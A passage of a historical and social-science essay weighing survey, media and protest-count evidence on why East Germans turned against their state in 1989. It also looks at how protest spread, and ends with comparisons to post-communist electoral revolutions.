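From 1966, the Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig carried out more than 400 studies of pupils, apprentices, young workers and students. Party officials had to approve the questionnaires, and the government kept the results secret until the autumn of 1989. It also stopped the institute from surveying the whole population, so the researchers went to schools, universities and firms. From 1983 they asked young people whether they felt closely attached to East Germany.

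| Date | Apprentices strongly attached | Young workers strongly attached | Students strongly attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 46% | 55% | 70% |
| 1985 | 51% | 57% | 70% |
| 1986 | 48% | 46% | 68% |
| May 1988 | 28% | 32% | 52% |
| October 1988 | 18% | 19% | not asked |
| February 1989 | not asked | not asked | 34% |

Strong attachment fell by about 30 percentage points in each group in two to three years. The institute surveyed only 150 young workers in May 1988, so its figure for them that month could be seven or eight points off by chance, but the October samples were much larger. The share of apprentices who fully agreed that socialism would prevail throughout the world also fell, from half in 1984 to a tenth in May 1988. Even among young members of the ruling party, the share who strongly identified with it fell from 81 percent in 1986 to 48 percent in the spring of 1989.

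These figures are evidence against the idea that everyone had always hated the government and hidden it. Most young people seem to have viewed East Germany fairly favourably in 1985. Many still did on the eve of the revolution. In a survey from the winter of 1988–89, 78 percent of respondents largely or fully agreed that they felt closely attached to the country, though only 23 percent agreed fully.

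An earlier fall in attachment to the state did not lead to a revolution. Between 1975 and 1979, the share of apprentices who were strongly proud to be citizens of their socialist state dropped from 57 to 40 percent, and the drop was nearly as large among workers and students. Attachment was higher again by 1983, but the institute had changed the question in the meantime, which may explain some of the recovery.

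The institute's researchers attributed the later collapse largely to Gorbachev. Young East Germans hoped that his reforms would reach their own country, but their leaders refused to adopt them. The share of students who felt strongly attached to the Soviet Union rose from 19 percent in 1985 to 36 percent in 1986, then fell to 16 percent by May 1989. Reform in Moscow looks like a structural cause because it was an outside change that affected everybody at once. But apprentices also talked to one another, and the surveys do not separate the effect of the reforms from discontent that may have spread through workshops, as a protest can.

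The institute's director, Walter Friedrich, sent a memorandum on 21 November 1988 to Egon Krenz, a member of the party leadership who replaced Honecker eleven months later. Friedrich warned that people would move away from the regime to a threatening extent within one to three years unless it gave them more openness and a real say. In the memorandum, published as *Der Direktor des Zentralinstituts für Jugendforschung (Leipzig) äußert sich zur zunehmenden Entfremdung* (Friedrich, 1988), he also complained that officials embellished the reports they sent to their superiors. He thought young people would leave the official youth organisation in large numbers if they could do so without consequences. This is evidence of preference falsification from before the revolution, and Friedrich had little to gain from reporting it. He forecast estrangement but did not mention an uprising.

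### How far fear could have distorted the answers

The institute's staff knew that people might be afraid to answer honestly. They handed out unmarked questionnaires to whole classes and collected them in a sealed urn, so that respondents could see that nobody could trace their answers. This probably helped, but a cautious apprentice might still have given the safe answer.

Suppose a share T of apprentices are truly attached to the state, and a share f of the others pretend to be. The survey will then record

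R = T + f(1 − T)

If f stays the same from one survey to the next, the recorded share changes by (1 − f) times the true change. Constant fear therefore makes a fall in support look smaller than it was. If 15 percent of unattached apprentices were pretending in both years, the recorded fall from 48 to 18 percent would correspond to a true fall from about 39 to 4 percent.

The trend could be false only if apprentices had become less afraid to answer honestly. If true attachment had been 18 percent throughout, 37 percent of the apprentices who felt no attachment would have had to pretend in 1986, and none of them in October 1988. Such a decline in fear would not be a change in private opinion, but it would also matter for the protests, because people who have become less afraid of a questionnaire may have become less afraid of a demonstration.

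### What visitors from the West noticed

A West German survey gives some idea of whether fear had declined. From 1968 to 1989 the polling company Infratest, working for the West German government, interviewed West Germans who had visited the East. It asked each visitor about the views of one East German, called Person X, with whom they had talked at length. The historian Gieseke analysed the results, which the government had also kept secret, in *Auf der Suche nach der schweigenden Mehrheit Ost* ("In search of the silent majority in the East", 2015).

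According to the visitors, 69 percent of these East Germans in 1986 and 66 percent in 1988 thought people had to be very careful about what they said or did. The share had been much the same since the late 1960s. The fall in young people's attachment therefore seems unlikely to have come mostly from a loss of fear, although people who are careful at work may not be equally careful on an anonymous form.

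Infratest's method largely avoided the fear of answering an official survey, since Person X had spoken privately to a friend or relative. But it missed East Germans without Western contacts, and the government forbade such contacts to many of its most loyal servants. Visitors might also have heard what they wanted to hear, or their hosts might have agreed with them out of politeness. Some visitors suspected that East German state security was behind the interviews and feared for their hosts, so they may have played down their hosts' criticism. Gieseke therefore treats the figures as rough trends and warns against reading much into small changes from year to year.

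The visitors' reports differ somewhat from the youth institute's findings on when opinion changed. The visitors described attitudes to the political system as fairly stable from about 1974 to 1988, and their descriptions changed sharply only in the interviews of May and August 1989. Infratest also asked visitors who had made several trips whether East Germans had become more or less satisfied with politics.

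| Year of interview | More satisfied | No change | Less satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 2% | 52% | 45% |
| 1985 | 5% | 71% | 23% |
| 1987 | 9% | 72% | 19% |
| 1988 | 5% | 59% | 35% |
| May 1989 | 2% | 47% | 51% |
| August 1989 | 1% | 28% | 71% |

Satisfaction appears to have worsened from 1988, and much faster in 1989. But 45 percent of visitors had noticed a decline in 1980, more than in 1988, and the protests came only nine years later. The August 1989 figure may partly reflect the start of the crisis, because Hungary had already begun taking down its border fence.

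The difference between the two series may come from age, since the institute studied the young and Infratest's visitors met people of all ages. Gieseke suggests another reason, that Western visitors were slow to notice change because they believed East Germany was unpleasant but stable. They missed that East Germans had begun to say at meetings, and to their bosses and party secretaries, what they had previously said only at home. The East German pollsters and security services recorded this much more accurately. Infratest concluded in 1987 that people had long since adapted to the political system.

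### What Western television did to support

We cannot tell from either series what caused opinion to change. Western television is an obvious candidate, because it showed East Germans a richer and freer country every evening. Simply comparing viewers with non-viewers would be misleading, since people who already disliked the government might have been keener to watch.

*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) uses a natural experiment to avoid this problem. Most of the Dresden district, in the south-east, was too hilly and too far from the transmitters to receive West German television. The paper uses a youth institute survey of 3,564 people, with an average age of 23, conducted from November 1988 to February 1989. In the Dresden district, 64 percent said they never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent in the seven other districts surveyed.

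The method compares average support in Dresden with average support elsewhere, then divides the gap by the share of people whose viewing depended on where they lived, about 62 percent. This gives the effect on those people, since location didn't change whether the others watched. On a four-point scale, Western television raised their attachment to East Germany by about 0.22 points, based on a gap of about 0.13 between the regions. With adjustments for age, sex and parents' occupations, the effect on three measures of support was 0.19 to 0.26 points. Kern and Hainmueller put the increase at 11 to 15 percent.

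This is the opposite of what most scholars had expected. The most likely explanation is that East Germans watched Western television for fun. Access to it raised young people's satisfaction with their leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It may also have made West Germany less appealing to them by showing unemployment and crime, but the evidence for that is weaker.

The result holds only if Dresden, apart from its poor reception, did not differ from the other districts in any way that affected political opinions. Kern and Hainmueller found Dresden's living conditions and its votes in the 1946 elections fairly typical. East Germans moved to another county only about once in a lifetime, so few people could have left Dresden for better reception. Fear would bias the result only if it was stronger in one region than another. Still, the main comparison is between one district and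 seven others, and something unmeasured about Dresden could explain the result. But a 1984 survey gave similar results, as did a comparison using 167 people from Greifswald, a north-eastern town that also had poor reception.

Applications to emigrate provide some behavioural evidence. Applicants could lose their jobs, so hardly anyone would have applied without wanting to leave. Within the Dresden district, counties without Western television had about 6.0 new applications a year per thousand residents between 1985 and 1988, against 2.8 in counties with full or partial reception. In the small town of Weissenberg, local officials reported that residents had withdrawn all their applications after putting up an illegal satellite dish. But the officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they had a strong reason to exaggerate.

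If Western television made East Germans more content, it should also have raised their thresholds for joining a protest. But viewers learned about protests and escapes from it, which may have changed how many others they expected to act. The survey measured only television's effect on support for the regime.

The effect on support could also have changed as the news changed. In *Sometimes less is more*, Gläßel and Paula (2020) studied the weeks before the revolution, when thousands of people were leaving through Hungary and East German television was censoring news of it. They combined weekly surveys of how viewers rated state television with daily records of what West German news programmes reported. Viewers disapproved of the censorship when they could compare the censored news with conflicting reports from the West.

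A viewer might have given kinder ratings than she felt, but if she did so by the same amount every week, the weekly changes would still be informative. If fear was fading over those weeks, some of the apparent rise in anger could be old anger that people now dared to admit. Comparing weeks or viewers with different access to Western reports helps only if fear was fading equally for all of them. The ratings also measure opinions of television, and someone can despise the evening news without wanting a new government.

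The two studies suggest that Western television could calm people in an ordinary year but anger them in a crisis. The anger was also a response to a common shock, because thousands of families could learn on the same evening that their government was lying about the refugees.

### What visits did

Conversation with West Germans may have had a different effect from West German television. In 1972 East Germany made it easier for West Germans to visit, with the simplest procedures in the local districts nearest the border. Stegmann (2018), in *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes*, compared districts just inside this area with those just outside it. Both groups lived under the East German government and could receive Western television.

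Districts in the programme had 13.5 percent more Western visitors than districts outside it, and about 25 percent more days of protest in 1989. In March 1990 the ruling party's successor won a 9.6 percent lower vote share in these districts. People there also cared less about being dutiful, a virtue the old government had promoted, and were 18.9 percent less satisfied with democracy in East Germany.

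This design assumes that nothing else relevant changed abruptly at the line. Stegmann found no significant differences across it in the 1946 vote, in protests during the 1953 rising, or in party membership before the programme began. He also repeated the calculations for 500 imaginary programme areas, to check that the results for the real one were unlikely to have arisen by chance. These checks make the comparison fairly convincing, though they cannot exclude a difference that nobody recorded.

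The study offers better evidence than the opinion surveys that something had made people readier to protest, because it measures protest directly. It fits the combined explanation well, because a policy from 1972 slowly changed people in some places, and those places protested more when the crisis came. But the 25 percent does not measure how much thresholds had fallen. If protests encouraged further protests, the visits might have caused only a small initial difference, which then grew. If b = 0.5 in Manski's equation, half of the final difference would come from people responding to other protesters. Protests could also have spread across the line, which would make the measured effect too small.

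The surveys of values date from the transition. If the districts in the programme had already had more protests by then, the protests might have changed people's values as well as being caused by them. Opinion was unstable at the time. In March 1989, 56 percent of pupils in the ninth and tenth grades felt fully that they were citizens of East Germany. In November, when a reformed socialist state seemed possible, 72 percent did, and by February 1990 only 44 percent did. The institute removed the middle answer after March, which explains some of the rise, but the November and February surveys offered the same answers.

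### What people remembered expecting

To find out whether East Germans themselves had seen the revolution coming, Kuran supplied a question for a survey that the Allensbach Institute carried out between 17 February and 15 March 1990. Most respondents said they had not expected what happened, and *Now out of Never* uses their answers as evidence that the revolution surprised them.

The survey took place several months after the Berlin Wall opened, when everyone knew the outcome. The hindsight error that Fischhoff found should therefore have led too many people to say they had foreseen it, so the real share who were surprised was probably higher than the survey found. A former official might have had his own reason to claim surprise, but that is unlikely to explain most people's answers.

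The surprise reflects what people expected and is little evidence of what they wanted. Someone could have wanted a new government since 1987 and still have been astonished to get one, because she did not know how many others agreed with her. Her surprise is also consistent with the structural explanation, since the Soviet decision not to intervene was secret.

### Why an opinion is not a threshold

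The best-supported conclusion is that young people's strong attachment to East Germany fell by about 30 points between 1986 and the winter of 1988–89. Older people's satisfaction probably also fell from 1988, but the evidence is much rougher. Friedrich suspected that adults had changed even more than the young, but admitted that nobody had exact information about them. Discontent had therefore risen before the first large marches, as the structural and combined explanations both require. That rise cannot explain why people marched in October 1989 rather than in October 1988, when young workers' attachment was already down to 19 percent.

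We also cannot convert these opinions into thresholds. Suppose two apprentices both tick "not at all attached". One has applied to emigrate and already lost his job, so he might march if 1 percent of the city did. The other hopes to go to university and might wait for 40 percent. They have different amounts to lose, so Kuran's simplest example, in which opinion alone determines the threshold, does not apply to them.

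Granovetter's examples show that even knowing the average threshold would not be enough to predict a cascade. Among apprentices, the share with little or no attachment to the state rose from 6 percent in 1986 to 28 percent in October 1988. That probably increased the number who would march early, but the size of the increase depends on what each of them had to lose. To measure it, the institute would have had to ask respondents how many others would need to be marching before they joined, and its party supervisors were very unlikely to approve that question.

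The closest thing to a record of falling thresholds is the criticism that the security services wrote down and Western visitors missed. A worker who told his party secretary at a meeting what he had previously told only his wife had become willing to take a risk he used to avoid. But his colleagues heard him, and may have spoken up at the next meeting because he had.

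## Whether protest caused more protest in East Germany

If one person's protest made others more willing to protest, the effect should be easiest to find in Leipzig. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) counts demonstrations there on thirteen Mondays in a row, from 25 September to 18 December 1989. Smaller gatherings came earlier. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* reports that about 1,200 people met at the Nikolaikirche on 4 September. The security forces did not use violence that day because of the Leipzig trade fair, but a week later they arrested 120 people in the churchyard, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *First Monday demonstration on the city ring*.

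### The Leipzig crowds, week by week

| Monday | Usual estimate of turnout | Events that day or later that week |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | about 5,000 | Surprised police do not intervene |
| 2 October | up to 20,000 | Police use force; protests in many places on 7 October |
| 9 October | 70,000 | Security forces withdraw |
| 16 October | 120,000 | Honecker loses his post on 18 October |
| 23 October | 250,000 to 320,000 | Marchers object to his successor, Krenz |
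| 30 October | about 300,000 | A million people demonstrate in East Berlin on 4 November |
| 6 November | 300,000 to 500,000 | Draft travel law that day; Berlin Wall opens on 9 November |
| 13 November to 18 December | lower than on 6 November | Six more demonstrations, then a break until January |

Estimates of the biggest crowds differ widely. German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)* gives the lower figure for that day. For 6 November, Lohmann gives more than 300,000 and the Museum in der Runden Ecke up to 500,000. The higher figure is hard to believe, even allowing for the marchers who came from elsewhere, because only about 440,000 people aged 15 or over lived in Leipzig.

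The figure of 70,000 for 9 October appears almost everywhere and is probably wrong. The government kept foreign correspondents out of the city that night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *70,000 Join Protests in E. Germany*, so they could not make their own counts. In *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹* ("The production of historical 'facts'"), the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp (2012) uses interviews with members of Leipzig's opposition groups to explain how the figure arose. By his account, journalists in Berlin were telephoning the church office for a number, and four activists sat down to agree on one. One suggested 50,000 and another 90,000, so they settled on 70,000. On later Mondays they cycled out to meet the march and guessed again, and their contact in Berlin always told them there must be more people than the week before. Part of the steady growth in the table may therefore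 come from how the activists produced the figures.

Opp and a colleague later made a better estimate. They used photographs and marchers' recollections to work out where the crowd had stood, measured the area as 41,500 square metres, and judged from the photographs that three or four people stood on each square metre. That gives between 124,500 and 166,000 people. The usual figure would mean fewer than 1.7 people per square metre.

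A survey in the autumn of 1990 supports a similar figure. Of the 1,225 Leipzigers who answered the question, 320, or 26 percent, said they had marched on 9 October. That would be about 115,000 of the city's residents aged 15 or over, not counting visitors, and the sampling error should be only two or three percentage points. Respondents answered in sealed envelopes and admitted to past membership of the ruling party about as often as the party's records implied, which makes it less likely that many falsely claimed a part in a famous event. Measuring a square and surveying residents are prone to quite different errors, so their rough agreement makes Opp's correction convincing.

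On Opp's corrected figures, the crowd grew six- to eightfold between 2 and 9 October, while the government was threatening to shoot. The largest jump in the series therefore came before the security forces backed down. If the usual figure of 120,000 for 16 October were right, the crowd would have stayed the same size or shrunk over the following week. But Opp thinks the estimates for other Mondays are wrong too, so we know very little about how fast the crowds grew after the 9th.

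### The retreat of 9 October

The government had planned to prevent any march that evening. Chronik der Mauer, a German history site about the Berlin Wall, describes a force of about 8,000 police, soldiers, state security troops and factory militia. Another 5,000 party members and state employees had orders to defeat the regime's enemies in argument. If a march formed anyway, the security forces were to split it into groups, surround them and arrest the ringleaders.

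The security forces were waiting at the central railway station when the march came towards them, and they withdrew because of its size, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *6.35 p.m.: The regime is forced to retreat*. Size may not have been the only reason, since civil rights activists had handed out 30,000 leaflets asking both sides to refrain from violence, and some party officials had also called for calm. But on Opp's figures there were between 16 and 21 marchers for each of the 8,000 men, compared with the two or three each would have faced had the crowd been the same size as the previous week's.

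The police retreat on 9 October is the clearest evidence from East Germany that protest made further protest easier, because the crowd helped cause it. A woman who first marched on 16 October because she no longer feared the police was therefore responding to the people who had marched on the 9th, even if she had no idea how many there were. But the retreat cannot explain why so many people came on the 9th.

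### The crowd as evidence about the government

Lohmann (1994) thinks people learned from the size of the crowds how bad their government was. Her paper, *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, covers 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, which fell into five cycles between September 1989 and April 1991. The table shows the first cycle.

In Lohmann's theory, each person has some private experience of the government, such as being refused a travel permit or having a son expelled from university. A person could dismiss one bad experience as bad luck. When many people protest, onlookers learn that others have had bad experiences too, and the government loses support among people who had given it the benefit of the doubt. Lohmann calls this process an *informational cascade*.

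Onlookers learn little about their government when committed opponents march, because those people would march against almost any communist government. They learn more from moderates, who march only if officials have treated them badly. Suppose committed opponents make up 2 percent of a city and moderates another 10 percent. If the government is tolerable, officials have mistreated a fifth of the moderates, and 4 percent of the city marches. If it is malign, they have mistreated three-fifths, and 8 percent marches. An onlooker who sees 8 percent marching can conclude that the government is malign.

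Suppose instead that everybody knows committed opponents make up 6 percent of the city. If the government were malign, 12 percent would march, so a turnout of 8 percent is good news for the government. The political effect of a march therefore depends on how far turnout exceeds what people expected, and a few thousand unexpected marchers can damage a government more than a huge crowd that everyone expected.

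On this theory, a government has reason to make marchers look like extremists. According to the Museum in der Runden Ecke, the party newspaper in Leipzig called the marchers hooligans after the march of 2 October. Leipzigers who had seen ordinary people they knew in the crowd would have found this harder to believe than readers who had not been there.

The main rival to Lohmann's theory is safety in numbers, the idea that people join because each marcher runs less risk in a larger crowd. Lohmann's theory better fits how the protests ended, because turnout had fallen by late November even though marching was much safer than in early October. Lohmann argues that the demonstrations had already revealed what they could about the regime, so another one would change few minds. But it is also plausible that turnout fell because people had less to march for once the Wall was open. That would be compatible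 with safety in numbers, so the decline does not settle the matter.

Lohmann also finds that protest was weaker when it was better organised, and notes similar patterns in Italy and West Germany. This fits the theory if onlookers learn less from a crowd that an organisation has assembled. But organisations may have taken time to form, and so been strongest when enthusiasm was already fading.

The crowd of 9 October is hard to explain by safety in numbers, because people had to decide whether to come before they could see how many others would. Lohmann's theory can explain the turnout if the 20,000 marchers of 2 October surprised Leipzigers. Checking this would require a record from that week of how many marchers they had expected. Lohmann's model also leaves out what people learn about repression from meeting the police at demonstrations, which was probably the most useful thing anyone learned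 on 9 October.

### Reading thresholds from the turnout

Braun (1995), in *Individual Thresholds and Social Diffusion*, shows that simple threshold distributions correspond to familiar theories of how things spread through a population, and illustrates this with the Leipzig demonstrations. Such a model can fit the Leipzig figures well without showing that marchers influenced one another.

We can see why by reading thresholds directly from the usual estimates. The first five crowds in the table were equal to 1.1, 4.5, 15.9, 27.3 and 56.8 percent of Leipzigers aged 15 or over, taking the lower figure for 23 October. If each crowd consisted of everyone whose threshold the previous crowd had reached, as in Granovetter's rule, then 4.5 percent of people had thresholds of 1.1 percent or less, 15.9 percent had thresholds of 4.5 percent or less, and so on.

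These thresholds fit the turnout perfectly because thresholds derived this way fit any series of rising numbers. Granovetter acknowledged this circularity. Braun's simple distributions are a stricter test because they could fit badly, but people who ignore one another can also produce those curves.

The thresholds also depend on the usual estimate of the crowd on 9 October, which was a guess made in a church office. If we use Opp's estimate instead, the share of people with thresholds of 4.5 percent or less rises from 16 percent to between 28 and 38 percent. That change alone would make Leipzigers seem far more willing to follow a small crowd.

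The fall in turnout after 6 November is more informative than the rise. If thresholds had stayed fixed, everyone who marched on the 6th should have marched again on the 13th, because they had just seen a larger crowd than the one that first brought them out. Many of them stayed at home. Either their thresholds had changed or they were responding to something besides the size of the crowd, and the obvious explanation is the opening of the Wall on the 9th. A model with fixed thresholds therefore cannot account for the whole series, even if it fits the first seven weeks well.

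### What participants reported

Opp's survey was part of a larger study with Peter Voss, an East German pollster, and Christiane Gern, a West German researcher. They questioned 1,300 Leipzigers in late 1990, along with 209 members of opposition groups and another 19 citizens. Their book, *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, appeared in German in 1993 and in English in 1995.

They argue that the demonstrations needed little organisation because people already knew where to go. Prayers ended at six o'clock every Monday at the Nikolaikirche, which was close to a large central square. Opp describes this as a *focal point*, an obvious place for people to meet when they cannot make arrangements. Someone with a grievance could go there independently, expecting others with grievances to think of the same place. Many people could therefore have gathered on 25 September without following an earlier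 crowd. They would still have relied on one another, since few would have gone if they had expected to be alone.

Opp and colleagues also had to explain why anybody took the risk of protesting when one more marcher makes almost no difference to the outcome. They argue that people overestimate their own influence, and many respondents did say they had believed their participation would matter.

In her review of the book, Lohmann objects that such a belief might be accurate. She imagines ten people, at least three of whom must protest to bring down a government. Its fall is worth 1 to each of them. Protesting costs each person some amount between 0 and 1, and only that person knows how much. One person's protest decides the outcome if exactly two of the other nine join, so it is worth protesting when the chance of this is greater than the cost. If everyone whose cost is below ĉ protests, ĉ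 has to satisfy

36ĉ²(1 − ĉ)⁷ = ĉ

The left-hand side is the chance that exactly two of nine others have costs below ĉ. The equation holds when ĉ is 0, about 0.036 or about 0.282. At 0.282, more than a quarter of people protest on average, and each correctly believes they have a 28 percent chance of deciding the outcome, so people can protest without overestimating their influence. If everyone overestimated this chance by a tenth, the solution at 0.282 would rise only to 0.297. The solution at 0.036 would fall to 0.032, so overestimating their influence does not always make people more likely to protest.

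This answers Opp's argument for a group of ten, but Leipzig was much larger. Suppose each of 440,000 residents marches with a probability of 26 percent, independently of the others. Even if the turnout needed to bring down the government is exactly the expected turnout, the chance that one person's presence is decisive is only about 1 in 700. It seems unlikely that many people would have risked being shot for that. Lohmann accepts that crowds this large challenge theories of self-interested protest, and that people may well overestimate their influence. People could also have marched out of anger, or for the relief of no longer pretending to support the government, a motive Kuran's model includes.

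Lohmann's other objection, hindsight, is harder to answer. She doubts that people would have remembered feeling so influential if the revolution had failed. Putting answers in a sealed envelope makes people less tempted to lie to an interviewer, but it does not correct their memories. The answers about who marched are therefore better evidence than the answers about why they marched.

The survey also asked people which demonstrations they had attended, so researchers can check whether people who had more to lose joined later, as they would if thresholds depend on risk. But the same order would appear if each person had ignored the crowds and waited until the government looked weak enough.

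### Places without Western television

Comparing towns can show more than a single series from Leipzig, especially if some towns were less likely to hear about the protests. Many writers have thought that West German television spread the revolution, and the historian Mary Sarotte makes this case in Time. Protesters secretly filmed the march of 9 October and smuggled the tape to West German stations, whose news programmes many East Germans could watch. In her account, viewers saw the security forces retreating, which their own media would not have shown them, and more of them found the courage to protest in their home towns.

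If so, areas that could not receive these broadcasts, chiefly the Dresden district and parts of the north-east, should have had less protest. Kern (2011), in *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes*, appears to have been the first to test this. Using regional data and a survey, Kern found no such effect.

Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern (2015), in *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television on protest*, repeated the test in more detail. They used terrain and transmitter data to calculate television signal strength across the country, then divided counties into those with and without reception. They compared the two groups using records of 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990. The records came mainly from the interior ministry, which collected daily reports from local police, and from the state security service. Police records are a better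 source than newspapers, which tend to miss protests in small towns, although local officers may also have missed some.

Counties with Western television were no more likely to have protests than similar counties without it, after accounting for more than 20 other differences, including economic conditions and the strength of local social networks. The researchers report in *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (Good Authority, 2015) that the result was the same when they looked only at each county's first protest, when they allowed for protests spreading between neighbouring counties, and when they allowed for television having a different effect before and after the Wall opened. This is strong evidence against the idea that the revolution spread mainly to places where people could watch it on Western television.

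Grdešić, in *Television and protest in East Germany's revolution, 1989-1990*, reached a different conclusion by comparing the content of news programmes with the number of protests over time. In the first phase of the revolution, more West German coverage of protests was associated with an increase in protest. But journalists and protesters may both have been reacting to the same events. A week in which thousands of refugees left the country could have produced more coverage and more marches even if television had no effect on protest. The comparison between counties avoids this problem because a refugee crisis was news in all of them.

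### Radio in the rising of 1953

East Germany's revolt of June 1953 provides another test. About 500,000 people took part, and it spread across the country very quickly before the authorities crushed it. Observers on both sides of the Cold War gave much of the credit or blame to RIAS, an American-run radio station in Berlin, and historians have largely agreed.

*Mass media and the diffusion of collective action in authoritarian regimes* (Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff, 2018) tested this by comparing towns and villages with stronger and weaker signals from the station. It found no evidence that the broadcasts spread the protests, and its results suggest that social ties probably played an important part instead.

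The evidence about social ties is weaker than the evidence about radio, because hills and distance did not determine who had friends in which town. Towns with many ties to each other may also have shared grievances, which is Manski's reflection problem again.

### What the missing broadcast effect could mean

Towns may not have influenced one another at all, and people in each may have reacted separately to the refugee crisis and the government's visible weakness. The studies of television and radio cannot rule this out. They also provide little evidence about influence within Leipzig, where people could see the marches from the pavement. The retreat of 9 October makes it very hard to believe that protest there had no effect on later protest.

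News of the marches may also have encouraged people but reached nearly everyone even without Western broadcasts. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) quotes Kern's description of the East German media, which at first ignored the protests and later blamed them on "antisocial thugs". People could learn of a protest even from a hostile report. Others could have heard by telephone or from relatives in nearby counties.

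This could hide a large effect. Suppose hearing about a successful march doubles the chance that a town will hold its own protest in a given week, from 10 to 20 percent. If 90 percent of towns with Western television hear about the march, an average of 19 percent of all towns in that group will protest. If word of mouth carries the news to 75 percent of towns without Western television, the average for that group will be 17.5 percent. The difference is only 1.5 percentage points, which researchers could easily fail to detect.

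Western television may also have had opposite effects that cancelled out. Kern and Hainmueller found that it made young East Germans somewhat more content with their state. Suppose a county would have had ten protests without Western television. If years of greater contentment cut that number to eight, and news of the marches then raised it by a quarter, the county would again have ten. Counties with and without Western television would look the same, even though the news had strongly increased protest where people could watch it. The comparison measures the total effect of having Western television, but Sarotte's claim is about a few news reports in one autumn.

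Dresden may be a poor comparison for another reason. In early October, trains carrying refugees to the West passed through its main station, and the police had to stop people from jumping aboard. Nothing similar happened in most places with good reception. If the events at the station encouraged protest in the Dresden area, they could have made up for the missing broadcasts. But Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern got the same result with other subsets of counties, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

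The best-supported explanation is that protest spread through personal contact, although the evidence is indirect. This explanation fits the 1953 results and perhaps Stegmann's finding that districts with more Western visitors had more days of protest in 1989. However, those visits may have changed what people wanted over many years, without bringing news of protests elsewhere.

Visitors to Leipzig may also have spread the protests. Thousands of people travelled there for the march of 9 October, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *The day of decision*, and they could tell their families and colleagues that nobody had fired. If they did spread the protests, towns with a direct train to Leipzig should have held their first demonstrations earlier than towns at the same distance without one. The railway lines dated from long before 1989, so they could not have been a result of the protests.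 Researchers would still have to check that the towns on the lines did not have more factories, students or discontent to begin with.

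## How studies of other uprisings separate imitation from shared causes

In 1989, six countries lost Soviet protection and could follow one another's news, so researchers have very little to compare. Other uprisings offer more cases, and some left records of who could have heard about whom.

### Galton's problem and the stolen elections

In 1889 Francis Galton criticised a study by Edward Tylor, who had found that certain economic and family customs went together in many societies and thought that one explained the other. Galton asked whether the societies were separate cases. If ten peoples had taken both customs from a common source, they were closer to one case than to ten. Beissinger's *Structure and Example in Modular Political Phenomena* (2007) applies this objection, known as *Galton's problem*, to revolutions. Counting East Germany and Czechoslovakia as two independent tests of a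 theory makes the same mistake.

Beissinger studied the revolutions that followed fraudulent elections in Serbia (2000), Georgia (2003), Ukraine (2004) and Kyrgyzstan (2005). Activists clearly copied earlier movements. Georgian activists visited Belgrade in the spring of 2003 and within days of returning founded a youth movement, Kmara, which adopted the clenched-fist logo of the Serbian movement Otpor. Former Otpor activists then trained fourteen leaders of Ukraine's movement, Pora.

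But people who copied a logo from another country's revolution might have revolted anyway. To test whether foreign examples made protest more likely, Beissinger listed 29 elections in 14 post-communist countries between 2000 and 2006, all of which international monitors had found seriously flawed. The list includes elections that no protest followed, so it avoids the error of studying only governments that fell. Protests followed 14 of the 29 elections, and they were more common where Beissinger found foreign influence, meaning that local people had referred to revolutions elsewhere or that outsiders were helping. Chance alone would produce a pattern this strong less than one time in a hundred.

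That evidence is weaker than it seems. Reporters write down the speeches of opposition leaders who draw crowds, so researchers have much less to read from leaders who don't. People who would have protested anyway may still wave a Georgian flag. Foreign organisations may send help to places where they already expect protest. The calculation about chance also treats the 29 elections as independent, which is the assumption Galton questioned.

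Beissinger's figures for each protest's size allow a comparison that doesn't rely on anyone's statements. Seven of the countries held flawed elections both before and after Georgia's revolution of November 2003.

| Country | Largest protest after a flawed election, 2000 to October 2003 | Largest protest after a flawed election, December 2003 to 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | none | 1,000,000 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 3,000 | 15,000 |
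| Belarus | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Azerbaijan | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Albania, Russia, Tajikistan | none | none |

Comparing each country with itself removes the influence of anything that stayed the same, such as its size or history. Protests grew in four countries and shrank in none. But the elections differed. Ukraine's first was for parliament and its second for president, and Albania's opposition won in 2005, so it had nothing to protest about. American money is a more serious problem, because a sponsor who supports several oppositions at once is a shared cause, even if earlier successes encouraged the sponsor. The US government reportedly spent $41 million on Serbian opposition groups before the revolution there and $65 million on promoting democracy in Ukraine before 2004.

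### Whether example can replace favourable conditions

In the combined explanation of 1989, structural change lowers the number of other protesters people need to see before they join. Beissinger adds that protests by others can also make up for a group's lack of structural advantages. Groups with more advantages act first, and each success makes it easier for a group with fewer to follow. Among 40 nationalities in the Soviet Union between 1987 and 1992, the larger ones were more likely to hold separatist demonstrations and held them earlier. Many less urbanised groups without a republic of their own joined only in 1990, after the Baltic movements had shown what was possible.

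This order would also appear if nobody copied anyone and each group waited until the central government was weak enough for it to succeed alone. To show that example mattered, we would need a case where similar groups had failed before there was an example to follow, and a later group succeeded in the same conditions even though the government was no weaker.

Kyrgyzstan comes closest to separating imitation from shared causes. Of ten conditions that Beissinger thought would help a revolution, Georgia and Ukraine had all ten, Serbia had nine and Kyrgyzstan had seven. The Kyrgyz opposition never gathered more than about 15,000 people, and its leaders saw the unrest as preparation for a later election. Then thugs linked to the government beat demonstrators in the capital, and angry young people stormed the presidential palace. The example of the earlier revolutions may have brought those demonstrators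 to the capital, but the outcome also depended a lot on luck. Armenia had seven conditions too, by Beissinger's count, and crowds of 25,000 there in 2003 did not bring about a revolution.

Governments also learn from revolutions abroad. Two months after the Kyrgyz president fell, Uzbekistan's president had troops fire on demonstrators in the city of Andijan, killing up to 500. If rulers respond to a revolution abroad with more repression, fewer protests may follow, and a researcher who counts protests could miss that the revolution inspired people.

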